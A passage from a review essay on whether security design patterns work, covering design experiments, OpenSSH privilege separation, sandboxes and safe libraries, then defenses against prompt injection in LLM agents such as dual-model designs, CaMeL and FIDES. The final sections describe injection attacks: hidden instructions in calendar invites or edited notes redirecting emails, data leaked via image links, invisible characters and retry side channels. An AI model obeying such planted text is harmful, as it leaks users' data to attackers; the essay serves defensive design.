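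Nearly all the programs returned the right data to the right person, but many lacked the structure the pattern prescribes. About two-thirds of the programmers could explain the pattern after implementing it. The programmers did better on the next pattern, perhaps because of practice, and understood the last and most complex one least.

Cunha and Pombo then gave the same programmers a set of reusable tests. The programmers labeled the parts of their code that played each role in the pattern, and the tests checked that those parts were present and correctly connected. Nobody had told the programmers what was wrong with their first attempts, but this time their code had no structural errors.

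There was no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from doing the exercise a second time. The tests also checked for the same structure that the researchers counted as the outcome, which made success likely. The first versions of Secure Factory mostly protected the data correctly, so their structural errors may not have made them less secure. Such errors might matter later, for example if another programmer changes the code assuming that all the security rules are in one place.

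There is little evidence that rearranging or annotating a catalog leads to better designs. The clearer gains came when software chose the template, enforced the policy or checked the result. *Evaluating the effectiveness of a security flaws prevention tool* (2024) also reports a controlled experiment in which programmers produced significantly better work with a tool based on allow-lists, which permit only approved items. To separate the value of the advice from that of the software, an experiment would need at least three groups: one with no help, one with a written catalog, and one with the same catalog built into a tool.

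### Who benefits?

Pedraza-García and colleagues thought that novices benefit more from detailed advice than from high-level concepts, which would explain why their result differed from those with professionals. This is plausible, but they arrived at the explanation after seeing the data, and it relies on comparing separate studies.

Labunets and colleagues directly examined the role of expertise. They began by interviewing 20 air traffic management specialists, who averaged seven years' experience in risk assessment. The more senior specialists tended to see a catalog as a checklist, which they would open after brainstorming to see whether they had forgotten anything. The researchers reasoned that novices would use a catalog to find the answers in the first place.

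They then gave the control tower task to 15 professionals from Italian air traffic management companies, who worked alone over two days. Nine of them had some knowledge of security. Among these nine, the four with a catalog averaged 4.12 for threats and the five without one averaged 2.80. For controls, the averages were 3.75 and 2.80. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.02 and p = 0.03).

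This is the best evidence that a catalog helps people who already know the subject, but it comes from only nine people. One unusually able person in a group of four can change the average a lot, and statistically significant results from small experiments tend to exaggerate the effect. The three expert graders also agreed with one another only moderately.

The other six professionals knew the domain but not security, and all had a catalog. They averaged 2.50 for both threats and controls, slightly below the security experts who had no catalog. The tests showed neither a difference nor equivalence. The data therefore don't establish Labunets and colleagues' conclusion that a domain-specific catalog is the second-best option when security expertise is too expensive. The professionals with catalogs were also split between the short one and the long one. Nobody without security knowledge worked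 without a catalog, in this experiment or in the one with students, so there is no way to tell how much the catalogs helped the people who would need them most.

Students are reasonable participants for some of these questions. A student of software architecture is close to the intended reader if the claim is that patterns help designers who know little about security. An experiment with students can also expose confusing instructions and compare two forms of advice under equal conditions. Students and professionals also overlap, since 44% of the students in Labunets and colleagues' experiment had worked for at least three years.

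Experiments with students can't show how much a professional would gain from patterns. The gain could be smaller than a student's, because an experienced designer may already know the solution, or larger, because an experienced designer may be better at adapting a general solution to a particular system. The results from the nine security experts suggest a larger gain, although people generally believe that patterns help novices most. Students' absolute scores also don't carry over well to professionals. Labunets and colleagues mention earlier work in which 70% to 80% of the threats that security novices reported were correct, while experts reported almost no incorrect threats. In their own study, the graders expected more of professionals than of students, so a score of 3 does not mean the same thing for both groups.

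Novices without a catalog can now ask a language model for advice, whereas in most of these experiments designers without a catalog had no help. *Selecting Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025) reports that researchers know little about how AI tools and professional experience affect people's choice of security requirements.

### What the experiments measured

The choice of outcome explains more of the disagreement than either documentation or expertise.

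| Experiment | Help provided | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yskout, Scandariato and Joosen (2015) | Security patterns | Security of a whole banking design; productivity | No difference detected |
| Pedraza-García and colleagues | Patterns or tactics | Mitigation of threats in a simple design | Patterns better |
| Labunets and colleagues, security experts | Catalog of threats and controls | Grades for the threats and controls chosen | Catalog better |
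| Abramov, Sturm and Shoval | Patterns with enforcement and automatic generation | Accuracy of database access rules; time | Pattern method better |
| Riaz and colleagues | Suggested templates | Requirements found from a reference list; efficiency | Templates better in most of the experiments |
| Cunha and Pombo | Tests of a pattern's structure | Structural errors | None with the tests |

The favorable results mostly come from narrow tasks that measure almost exactly what the help provides. For example, templates for security requirements help people list those requirements, and a method for specifying access rights helps people specify them. This is useful if designers usually get those parts wrong. In a complete banking system, however, a good login design is only one of many things that affect security, and differences in the teams' general ability can hide its effect. Patterns could improve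 the parts they address without detectably improving the security of the whole system. The experiments don't show whether this is what happened or whether patterns help with exercises but not with real design.

The participants' opinions were a poor guide to their performance. The banking teams liked patterns but didn't produce detectably better designs with them, and the students preferred the short catalog but didn't do detectably better work with it. The security experts with catalogs scored much higher than those without, yet they rated the risk assessment method as no more useful. So the finding by Riaz and colleagues that 80% of the 111 participants who had templates viewed them favorably is evidence that designers might be willing to use templates, but not that the templates work.

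A more informative experiment would measure the security of both the part of the system that a pattern addresses and the system as a whole. It would also have attackers test the finished system, and then have other programmers modify it to see whether the protection still works. The experiments in the table graded designs, lists, rules and code, but none tested a system under attack or after later maintenance.

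## Which security patterns reached working software

Programmers seldom record where a design came from, so there is little direct evidence of how many use security patterns. The clearest figure comes from the 2011 survey of practitioners in China, in which just over 20% had ever used one. The questionnaire behind that figure is probably the University of Toronto's *Survey Questions*, since its contact was Golnaz Elahi, the survey's first author.

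One of its questions lists ten sources of security advice, including textbooks, vendors' data sheets, databases of known vulnerabilities and "security design patterns". Respondents tick the ones they have used in the past or use routinely. The questionnaire doesn't define a pattern, and someone who looked one up once would count the same as someone who consults a catalog every week. At best, then, the 20% measures the share of people who had knowingly used something called a pattern, not how many systems contain one.

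Cordeiro and colleagues also cite, as a sign of low adoption, that organizations conduct only about 16% of the research on security patterns. That figure comes from a mapping study by Javan Jafari and Rasoolzadegan, which classified papers by where their authors worked, so it is not evidence of either low or high use. The count would miss a bank that used patterns in every project but published nothing, and would include a company laboratory that proposed a pattern nobody used. Javan Jafari and Rasoolzadegan warned that counting patents and commercial projects might reverse the balance between universities and industry.

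### Why the catalogs had few users

Cordeiro and colleagues blame inconsistent templates and the lack of a current catalog. Pattern writers have used more than 50 section headings since 1997, and most overlap with another. A section on "trade-offs", for example, covers some of what belongs under "consequences". A company that wants to use patterns has to learn several formats and either compile its own catalog or accept one that leaves out newer technology such as cloud computing.

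This can't be the whole explanation, because designers already had usable collections in the 2006 book, which describes all its patterns in one template, and its 2013 successor. Yet in 2018 van den Berghe and colleagues thought practitioners had little interest in security patterns, although the only figure they gave was from 2011. Nobody seems to have surveyed practitioners before and after a major catalog came out, which would be the obvious way to test the idea.

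Other writers blame the documentation. Javan Jafari and Rasoolzadegan attribute to Michaela Bunke the complaint that patterns lack concrete code examples. The experiments only weakly support blaming the documentation. Students given annotated entries had fewer alternatives to consider but took just as long to choose. Code examples might help more than annotations, since someone eventually has to write the code, but that experiment didn't test them.

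Security patterns were also largely missing from the procedures that companies followed. *The Place and Role of Security Patterns in Software Development Process* (Mazhelis and Naumenko, 2006) reviewed the main published methods for developing secure software, including those of Microsoft and the US standards agency NIST. Microsoft's method assigned a security adviser to each project and required a threat model, a code review and a final security review before release. Apart from a few methods proposed by pattern researchers, the methods mostly ignored security patterns, so a programmer could follow most of them without opening a catalog.

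Van den Berghe and colleagues think the problem is the patterns' content. In their view, most security patterns package a security feature neatly so that programmers can maintain it, but designers need help avoiding design flaws, such as a check that an attacker can bypass. Their example is the login system of an ordinary web application. The user enters a password, and the server sends back a session identifier, a string that the browser includes in every later request so the user doesn't have to log in again.

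Authenticator is one of two patterns that cover authentication, and its entry leaves out most of the practical details. One diagram relates the concepts and another repeats the sequence of actions, but neither shows where in the application to put the checks. A designer can find some of the answers in the patterns it references, such as Credential and Single Access Point, but then has to combine them correctly. Van den Berghe and colleagues consider the entry useful for teaching what authentication is, but much less useful for designing it.

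The other pattern, Security Session, stores the user's access rights in a session object that the system creates after login. Anyone who steals or guesses the session identifier can act as that user, so the identifier must be secret, tamper-proof and hard to guess. The entry hardly mentions secrecy and integrity. It states that identifiers should be unique and hard to guess, but not how to achieve this. Sequential numbers such as 1001, 1002 and 1003, for example, are unique but easy to guess.

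Van den Berghe and colleagues redrew the design to show its security-relevant parts:

- two stores of sensitive data, one for hashed passwords (passwords in a scrambled form that is hard to reverse) and one for sessions;
- two points at which the system enforces a check, one at login and one at every later request;
- the paths along which the password travels to the server and the identifier travels back, with the attacker drawn in as a participant;
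- the place where the system creates the identifier, with a label requiring it to be unique and hard to guess.

A designer can check an application against this drawing and notice, for instance, that a page skips the second check. The drawing omits logout and password changes, and its authors acknowledge that it is incomplete.

Their diagnosis fits the two examples well, but they call it an impression and did not have designers try the new notation. It also explains only why someone might stop reading a catalog, and many programmers probably never opened one. Most web programmers can get login sessions from a framework, a ready-made base for building applications, whose developers have already decided how to generate the session identifier. They don't need a better pattern for this unless they replace that part of the framework.

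### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

The best-documented case of a security pattern in wide use is privilege separation in OpenSSH, the free remote-login software. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* how they divided its server, sshd, into privileged and unprivileged parts. Previously, the process that handled each connection kept superuser rights, which let it do anything on the machine, although it needed them only occasionally, for example to open a terminal for the user.

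The security of the division depends on what the unprivileged process, which handles the network traffic, can request from the privileged one, called the monitor. The monitor has a table of the requests it accepts at each stage of a login. At the start it accepts only two, one for the parameters of a key exchange (the step in which the two machines agree on encryption keys) and one for a digital signature. After that, the unprivileged process can only request a check that a user name is valid, and then it can submit a password or other proof. The monitor accepts some requests only once, and it shuts down if any request arrives out of turn.

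The monitor also never releases the server's private key. The unprivileged process sends the monitor the data to sign and receives the signature. An attacker who takes over that process can therefore obtain a signature but cannot steal the key to impersonate the server later.

The hardest part comes after a successful login, when the unprivileged process has to take on the user's identity. Unix has no portable way for an ordinary process to do that, so the process packs up its state, including encryption keys, counters and half-processed data, and exits. The monitor then starts a new process with the user's rights, which unpacks the state and continues. The compression software's state was particularly hard to move intact, so Provos and colleagues wrote a special memory allocator for it. A designer who knew only the outline of the pattern would still have had to solve this problem.

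They changed about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines of code and added about 3,000. Only 25% of OpenSSH's own code still ran with special rights, or 32% including the libraries it relies on. From this they estimated that two-thirds of newly discovered bugs would no longer give an attacker extra rights. They called this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It assumes that bugs are spread evenly through the code, but some code is more complicated or more exposed than the rest, and an attacker who controls the unprivileged process will concentrate on the monitor.

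The record of actual flaws is better evidence. Provos and colleagues discuss five flaws that could each have given an attacker superuser rights in the undivided program.

| Flaw | Who could exploit it | Rights left to the attacker after the division |
|---|---|---|
| Integer overflow in code that checks network packets | Anyone able to connect | None beyond an unprivileged process |
| Memory error in the zlib compression library | Anyone able to connect | None beyond an unprivileged process |
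| Error in challenge-response login | Anyone able to connect | None beyond an unprivileged process |
| Off-by-one error in the code for channels | A logged-in user | The user's own |
| Error in passing Kerberos login tickets | A logged-in user | The user's own |

It is easier to design a defense against known flaws than against undiscovered ones. The Kerberos and challenge-response errors are therefore the most informative, since they apparently came to light after the programmers had built privilege separation. The official advisory on the challenge-response error named privilege separation as a solution. The zlib error is also informative because it was in another project's code, so checking OpenSSH's own code would not have found it.

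An attacker confined to the unprivileged process can still use up the machine's memory or processor time, look for information that helps an attack on another service, or connect to neighboring machines that trust this one because of its network address. Provos and colleagues also assumed that the operating system's interface was secure. The division does little about flaws in the privileged part. In 2024, more than two decades after the division was introduced, the "regreSSHion" vulnerability in that part could let a stranger run code with superuser rights on some Linux systems.

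OpenSSH's users got this protection without having to choose it. Provos wrote in *Separating OpenSSH's Privileges For Safety* that the project sidetracked him from his dissertation proposal. The 2003 paper credits the principle of least privilege and several earlier programs that divided their work among processes, such as the Postfix mail server, but mentions no pattern catalog. The Carnegie Mellon catalog listed OpenSSH's server as a known use in 2009, so it recorded a design that was already in wide use.

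OpenSSH's developers soon turned privilege separation on by default. It barely slowed logins, which took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775 on a laptop of the time. Almost 15 years later, in *release 7.5* (2017), they removed the option to turn it off. By then, OpenSSH had also sandboxed its unprivileged code by default for almost five years.

OpenSSH's developers have kept strengthening the design. In *release 10.0*, they moved the login code into its own program, so that it no longer shares memory with the code for the rest of the connection. heise's *OpenSSH 10 relies on standards for quantum-safe key exchange* presents this as a way to limit attacks on the login process, and gives regreSSHion as an example. If the server could not turn on part of its Linux sandbox, it used to log the error and carry on without it, to support systems that lacked the feature. Since OpenSSH's *release 10.4*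 (2026), the server stops instead. The same release added stricter checks on data passed between the separated processes.

Someone who installed the current version would get 24 years of corrections that a new server built from the 2003 paper would lack.

### A pattern turned into a library

Around the same time, another group tried to make privilege separation easy for other programmers. Kilpatrick (2003) wrote in *Privman* that the technique was not new but that few programmers used it because it was difficult to implement. Privman was a library of ready-made code that handled most of the implementation. This project did have a link to a catalog, since Kilpatrick cites the "Partitioned Application" entry in the Security Patterns Repository, which came from the same laboratory.

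To use Privman, a programmer adds one call at the start of a program to split it into an unprivileged process and a small privileged server. The programmer then replaces each sensitive operation, such as opening a protected file, with Privman's version. A configuration file lists what the program may do. For example, it might let a simple network service listen on one port and add lines to one log file, and the privileged server would refuse everything else.

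Kilpatrick converted a small web server by changing 26 of about 2,800 lines, and a much larger file server by changing 75 of about 32,000. In a load test, the file server supported an average of 217 users at once instead of 229, a loss of about 5%. Individual operations slowed down more. Opening a file took almost 20 times as long, but programs spend little of their time opening files.

The convenience weakened security. OpenSSH's monitor can refuse a second request for something that should happen only once, because its programmers knew the steps of a login. Privman is a general library, so it can't do this unless the programmer adds the steps for each program. If the configuration file allows too much, an attacker can ask the privileged server for what they want. Kilpatrick acknowledged that writing a correct and minimal policy was difficult, and that only deployment in commonly used servers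 would show the technique's long-term value. His two conversions show that adopting Privman took little work, but they don't show that anyone else adopted it.

Operating systems have since made confinement easier to program. On OpenBSD, a short call, pledge, lets a program give up abilities it doesn't need, and another, unveil, restricts it to chosen folders. *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (2024) describes them as simpler to use than their Linux counterparts. But the programmer still has to know the calls exist, add them to each program and choose the right limits.

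### Browsers, database queries and Google's libraries

Browser sandboxes spread much as OpenSSH's division did. A browser runs code from every site its user visits, and the software that interprets web pages is large and complicated. When Google released Chrome in 2008, it put the page-handling software in a sandbox and left file access to a more trusted process. An attacker who exploits a bug in the sandboxed code usually needs a second flaw to reach the rest of the computer. Other major browsers adopted similar designs, and hundreds of millions of people got a sandbox by installing an update.

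Chrome's original design protected the computer better than it protected websites from each other, because pages from different sites could share a process. In 2018, after researchers published the Spectre attacks, which can read other data in the same process's memory, Google made Chrome put different sites in separate processes by default on desktop computers. A small team had again decided for everybody, this time that the added protection was worth the extra memory it used.

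Parameterized database queries are the standard protection against SQL injection. To look up a customer, for example, the program sends the command with a placeholder for the name and supplies the name separately, instead of pasting it into the command. The database fixes the structure of the command before it fills in the name, so it treats whatever an attacker typed only as a name.

This defense is unusually strong because it does not depend on recognizing an attack. Database software has supported it for decades, yet SQL injection ranked third in MITRE's 2024 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. The ranking is based on how many vulnerabilities researchers report and how severe they are, so it doesn't measure what share of queries is safe, but it does show that programmers still make the mistake often enough to matter.

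One reason is that database software that offers the safe method usually accepts pasted commands as well, so each programmer has to choose the safe method every time. Another is that a placeholder can stand for a value, such as a person's name, but generally not for the name of a table or column. A programmer who wants to let users choose how to sort a list may therefore go back to pasting text.

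Google removed much of that choice. In *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024), Christoph Kern, a security engineer at the company, observes that the same kinds of flaws persist even though good advice, including Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, has been public for decades. He argues that it is unrealistic to expect every programmer to remember the rules in every line, so the tools and libraries should make these mistakes difficult to write.

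Cross-site scripting is the main example. It occurs when a website includes an attacker's text in a page and another visitor's browser runs that text as code. An attacker could use a comment on a news article to take over the account of everyone who reads it. The usual advice is to "escape" such text, which means rewriting special characters so that the browser displays them. But the right way to escape text depends on where in the page it goes, and a complex application may insert text in thousands of places.

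Google's libraries use a separate data type for text that is safe to put in a web page. Only a few carefully reviewed functions can produce that type, and they do the escaping. The functions that build pages accept only that type, so if a programmer tries to insert a visitor's comment directly, the program does not compile. A security reviewer must approve any exceptions and can concentrate on those few places. Similarly, the text of a database command has to come from the program's own source code, so a programmer can't paste a visitor's words into it.

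According to Kern, cross-site scripting became rare in the hundreds of Google web applications built this way. The result is important because it comes from working products over several years, and none of the experiments on designers measured anything similar. But it is the company's own account, there was no comparison group, and Google was also improving its testing and reviewing during those years. Google could enforce the rule because it controls its programmers' tools and keeps most of its code in one place, which is not true of most companies.

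Outside Google, cross-site scripting came first in the same MITRE ranking. Popular web frameworks such as React now escape text by default, but developers can bypass the escaping, and older applications don't benefit from it.

### Cheat sheets and lists of weaknesses

Van den Berghe and colleagues think practitioners are more likely to consult OWASP's cheat sheets than security patterns, because the cheat sheets are more practical. For example, the Security Session pattern has only a general requirement for session identifiers, while the cheat sheet on session management recommends at least 64 bits of randomness, which gives an attacker about 18 billion billion equally likely values to guess from. The cheat sheet on SQL injection lists parameterized queries first among its defenses and includes code in several programming languages.

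Lists of known problems also fit into daily work. In *Surveying Security Practice Adherence in Software Development*, Morrison reports on a survey of 11 security-focused open-source projects. Of 13 security practices, tracking vulnerabilities and following secure coding standards were the ones most often applied daily. People with more training in a practice tended to use it more, but use had no consistent relationship with how effective or easy they thought the practice was. Projects like these are more careful than most, so the survey is better evidence of which practices people prefer than of how common any of them is.

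In 2003 Kilpatrick complained that the advice available to programmers listed missteps but gave no positive guidelines. Security patterns were an attempt to supply those guidelines, but the lists of missteps seem to have found more readers. A vulnerability report gives a programmer a specific problem to fix now, while a pattern is most useful before any code is written, when fewer people are thinking about security. Some pattern writers have tried to combine the two in "misuse patterns", which describe an attack and then the patterns that counter it. Javan Jafari and Rasoolzadegan think this approach suits developers better.

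The advice is read often, but that does not prove it works. SQL injection has been on OWASP's own list of the top ten risks since 2003 and is still common.

### Catalog, library, default or obligation

The catalogs' contribution is the hardest to see in these cases. Experts divided OpenSSH by drawing on earlier programs, and the catalogs described their work afterward. Catalogs may have had unrecorded effects, for example if a teacher used one to prepare a course. But their writers promised to help designers without security expertise, and no such designer in these cases produced a safe system by reading an entry.

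Libraries helped, but developers can still use a library unsafely if it leaves important choices to them. *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (2025) found in interviews that developers could build security features that worked in practice, but many had trouble configuring security libraries safely. Parameterized queries have a milder form of this weakness, since a programmer can use the library and still paste an attacker's text directly into the query.

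Ordinary parameterized queries and Google's version both send the command and the data to the database separately. Google added a rule that the compiler enforces, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from removing the unsafe alternative. The comparison doesn't prove this, because Google also differs from other companies in its money, staff and testing.

Defaults had the widest reach. With OpenSSH and Chrome, a few people made a decision and everyone who installed the software got the protection, whether or not they had heard of it. Vendors of AI agents can set defaults in the same way. Microsoft had recognized the value of secure defaults by 2006, when Mazhelis and Naumenko listed "secure by default" among the principles of its development method. But a default depends on the judgment of whoever sets it. If OpenSSH's developers had got the division wrong, they would have given all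 their users the same flaw.

Requiring a security practice works when someone can check for compliance and punish violations. The 2025 interview study found that companies use techniques for designing security in from the start, but mainly in regulated fields. Regulation probably explains some of this, though companies in those fields may also have more to lose from an attack. Organizations can also require practices that make security worse. For years, many made staff change their passwords every few months because security standards called for it. In 2017 NIST advised against this, partly because people responded by choosing weak passwords and changing them in predictable ways.

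These examples are famous because they succeeded, so they are a poor guide to a new pattern's chances. There may be many other sound designs that hardly anyone adopted. Several respected programs already relied on privilege separation in 2003, but Kilpatrick remarked that few programmers used it then.

The successes also all solved problems that one team could handle for everyone, without knowing much about what each user was doing and with little difference that users would notice. Many security decisions can't be handled this way. A library can correctly escape every comment on a hospital's website, but somebody at the hospital still has to decide which staff may see a patient's discharge instructions. Access control is the largest group in Cordeiro and colleagues' catalog, and a vendor can supply the mechanism for it but not the rules. For such decisions, written guidance may matter more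 than the OpenSSH and Chrome cases suggest.

A fairer study would choose the patterns before checking which had succeeded. Researchers could take every entry in the 2006 book, look for each design in a random sample of software from before and after publication, and ask the programmers where they learned it. Javan Jafari and Rasoolzadegan recommended a study that would be a first step, measuring how common and mature security patterns are in active software projects.

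## Privilege separation for agents and the argument that it is safe

OpenSSH's developers assumed that an attacker might take over the process that handles connections from unknown users, so they limited what that process could request. Agents need a similar division because an attacker has to find a programming error to take over part of OpenSSH, but may need only a persuasive sentence in a calendar invitation to take over a language model. Designers therefore have to treat any model that reads untrusted text as if the text's author already controlled it.

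Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their six patterns on one rule. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action that harms the system or its surroundings. At a minimum, the agent can't have tools that could leak or corrupt data. Its output must also be safe for whoever receives it, which rules out, for example, a link that carries private data to an attacker's website when the user clicks it.

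The safety argument for these designs assumes that the model may obey an attacker, and relies on the ordinary software around the model to prevent any damage. This is potentially stronger evidence than a good test result because it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. But the argument holds only if the designer has identified every untrusted input and every consequential action, and if the software enforces the separation.

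### The six patterns

The action selector is the simplest pattern. The model translates the user's request into one of several actions that programmers wrote in advance, and nothing an action returns goes back to the model. A shop's chatbot might, for example, fetch a link to the customer's last order or send the customer to the page for changing a password. Because the model never reads the shop's data, text in that data can't redirect it. A hostile customer can still pick any action on the list, so every action has to be safe for anyone to trigger. The pattern is also inflexible. For an assistant that finds and sorts files, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues thought it would shift most of the work to the programmers and waste most of the model's ability to handle vague searches.

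In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything the tools return, so text that arrives later can't add a call to the list. This is a form of control-flow integrity, the computer security term for keeping a program on the paths its designers allowed. An attacker may still influence what goes into each call, which can make a harmless-looking command do damage. For example, if a file assistant has committed to a search command and a move command, instructions in a malicious file could lead it to find confidential documents and move them to a public network drive. The pattern also doesn't suit tasks where the choice of each step depends on what the previous one found.

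Map-reduce, named after a method for processing large datasets in pieces, isolates the pieces from each other. For example, an agent that has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department starts a separate model for each file, and each model may answer only yes or no. A final step then collects the files that got a yes. A malicious file may be wrongly counted as an invoice, but its author could have achieved that with a fake invoice, and the file can't affect how the others are classified. If the final step uses a model with tools, software must first check that the answers are in a form that can't contain instructions, such as numbers. The pattern only works for tasks that split into independent pieces with short answers. A shopping assistant built this way can report how many reviewers found a toaster easy to use, but only if someone defined that category beforehand.

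The dual-model pattern is more general. It comes from the programmer who gave prompt injection its name. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a privileged model, which takes the user's instructions and can use tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. A third part, the controller, is ordinary software that passes things between them. If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the system works like this:

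1. The privileged model requests the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name `$VAR1`, and gives the privileged model only the name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller inserts the real text and sends it to the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and reports that it is ready.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user, and the controller replaces the name with the summary.

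The privileged model has handled the email without reading it. Willison allowed that model to see the quarantined model's output only if the controller can verify it, as with a choice from a fixed set of categories. The privileged model must refer to any other output by a variable name, without seeing the content, because even a summary could contain an injected instruction.

An attacker can't make the privileged model call a tool this way, but can still control the summary. The attacker could use it to try to persuade the user to copy private data into a website, for example. If the summary contains an image whose web address includes the private data, just displaying the image sends the data out, so the controller has to restrict links and images too. Willison called his solution "pretty bad". He expected it to make assistants more complicated to build and worse to use, and worried that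 a single mistake in passing text around would undo the protection.

In the code-then-execute pattern, the privileged model writes its whole plan as a short program, which can call tools and quarantined models. For the request to send today's schedule to John Doe, the program might be:

```
schedule = read_calendar("today")
text = quarantined_model("Format this as a list", schedule)
send_email(to="john.doe@company.com", body=text)
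```

A program can include loops and conditions, so it can handle more tasks than a fixed list of calls. Other software can also inspect the program and trace each piece of data through it. But the model must write the program before it receives any data, so the format of each tool's results must be predictable.

Context minimization addresses a different threat, malicious instructions in the user's own prompt. The user may be hostile, or may have pasted in text from an attacker's website. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds instructions to offer a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the system then deletes the customer's words before the model writes its answer. The instructions can't directly influence the answer, although they could still have influenced the query. The answer also can't address anything the customer said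 that isn't in the query.

### The protected calendar assistant

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend plan-then-execute, the dual model and code-then-execute for an assistant that handles email and calendars. The table also applies the other three patterns, based on their general descriptions. In each case, the user wants to send today's schedule to John Doe, and an outsider has hidden a sentence in an invitation.

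| Pattern | How the assistant does the task | What the hidden sentence can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks a ready-made "email my schedule" action | Appear in the email, if the action copies descriptions | No help with requests that programmers did not foresee |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes two calls, reads the calendar and writes the email | Change the body of the email | The calendar's contents can't lead to new steps |
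| Map-reduce | A separate model reduces each entry to a time and a category | Misstate its own entry | John doesn't see titles or descriptions |
| Dual model | The privileged model sends a variable that the quarantined model filled | Change the body of the email | A more complicated system |
| Code then execute | A program passes the calendar through a quarantined model | Change the body of the email | The model needs to know the calendar's format in advance |
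| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes the email | Anything it could do without protection | The email can't reflect details of the request |

With a fixed plan, the email can go only to John, because the user supplied his address. But the attacker can still insert text that appears to come from the user, such as a request that John approve a payment.

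The same design protects much less in another example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. The user asks the assistant to answer an email by searching other recent messages for whatever the sender requested, so the plan has to include searching the inbox and replying to the sender. If the sender is the attacker, a hidden instruction in the email can change what the assistant searches for and have it encode the results in the reply as invisible characters. The attacker then gets the data even though the assistant makes only the calls it planned. So a designer can't call the assistant safe without saying which requests it will accept.

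One way to protect the message body is to keep free text from reaching whatever writes it. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) does this for an assistant that arranges meetings by email. A quarantined model reads the other person's messages and returns a list of suggested times, each chosen from a fixed set of slots. The privileged model compares the list with the user's calendar and picks new times to offer, and a separate model that has never seen the messages writes the reply. The assistant can therefore negotiate with a stranger, which it couldn't do if the privileged model learned nothing about what the stranger wrote.

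Jacob and colleagues allow four types of data to cross the boundary: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list that the designer has checked. They also limit the length of lists, because a long enough list of numbers could encode an instruction. An attacker can still lie within these limits, for example by claiming to be free only on Friday, but can't ask for the user's other appointments.

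### CaMeL and data labels

John's address is safe because the user supplied it. The dual-model pattern has a gap when the agent has to look up an address, as Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out when they introduced their system CaMeL in 2025. Willison (2025) described the flaw and accepted the criticism in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

In their example, the user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model plans to find the notes, have the quarantined model extract the name and the address, fetch the document and send it. An attacker who can edit the notes tells the quarantined model to return a different address. The privileged model sees only a variable name in place of the address, so it sends the document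 to the attacker.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL uses the code-then-execute pattern and adds a check on the data. The privileged model writes the plan in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter runs it. The interpreter records which values each new value came from and attaches tags, called capabilities, that show where data originated and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the security policy for that tool.

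In Bob's case, the address came from the notes, which other people can edit, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted. A policy might let the agent email trusted addresses but require it to ask the user about any others, so it would stop before sending the document to the attacker. The design may also help with privacy, as Willison noted. The quarantined model has an easier job, so a small model on the user's own computer might be enough. The company that runs the privileged model would then never see the user's documents.

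*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a similar system built at Microsoft at around the same time. FIDES gives every piece of data two labels. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. Anything made from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

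FIDES can then enforce two basic policies. The first allows a consequential tool call only if trusted data alone led to it. The second allows a message only if every recipient may read everything that went into it. The second policy limits the damage from prompt injection, since even a hijacked agent can't send data to people who aren't allowed to see it, but it doesn't stop the injection by itself.

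These rules could make an agent useless after it reads its first email, because everything it did next would depend on untrusted text. FIDES avoids this by storing a tool's result in a variable when reading it would make the conversation less trusted or more secret. The planning model can read all other results directly. FIDES also labels the type of each answer from the quarantined model. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so a policy can let it influence an action while still blocking free text from the same email.

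CaMeL's successors change different parts of its design. CaMeL's policies are Python functions that the interpreter runs at each tool call, so a problem may appear only after part of the plan has run. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds automated checks before the plan runs, using temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) drops the rule that a quarantined model can have no tools. Instead, labels determine which tool calls a model may still make after it has read untrusted text. This would let an agent follow up on what it finds in an untrusted document when doing so is harmless.

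### What has been proved

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL's designers described strong guarantees but did not prove that its data tracking is sound, and that they called formal proof a crucial direction for further work. Garby, Gordon and Sands examined the tracking and found two leaks.

The first is a version of a problem that computer scientists have known about for decades. In outline, a program that should keep a bank balance secret could do this:

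```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(...)
```

If the balance is above the threshold, the third line changes `tmp`, and the interpreter marks it as secret. The program then skips the change to `rich` in the fourth line, so the interpreter never marks `rich` as secret and allows the last line to send the email. If the balance is lower, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out. Anyone who sees whether the email arrives therefore learns whether the balance is above the threshold.

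An attacker can't simply dictate this program, because CaMeL's privileged model writes the plan before any untrusted text arrives. The plan would have to contain such a sequence for some other reason. The example still shows the risk of relying on tracking that looks right, since CaMeL blocks the obvious version, in which the program sends the email directly from the first condition.

The second leak is in the code that retries a failed plan, which runs outside the interpreter. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit of it. The retry code doesn't carry the secrecy labels over from one attempt to the next, so repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret.

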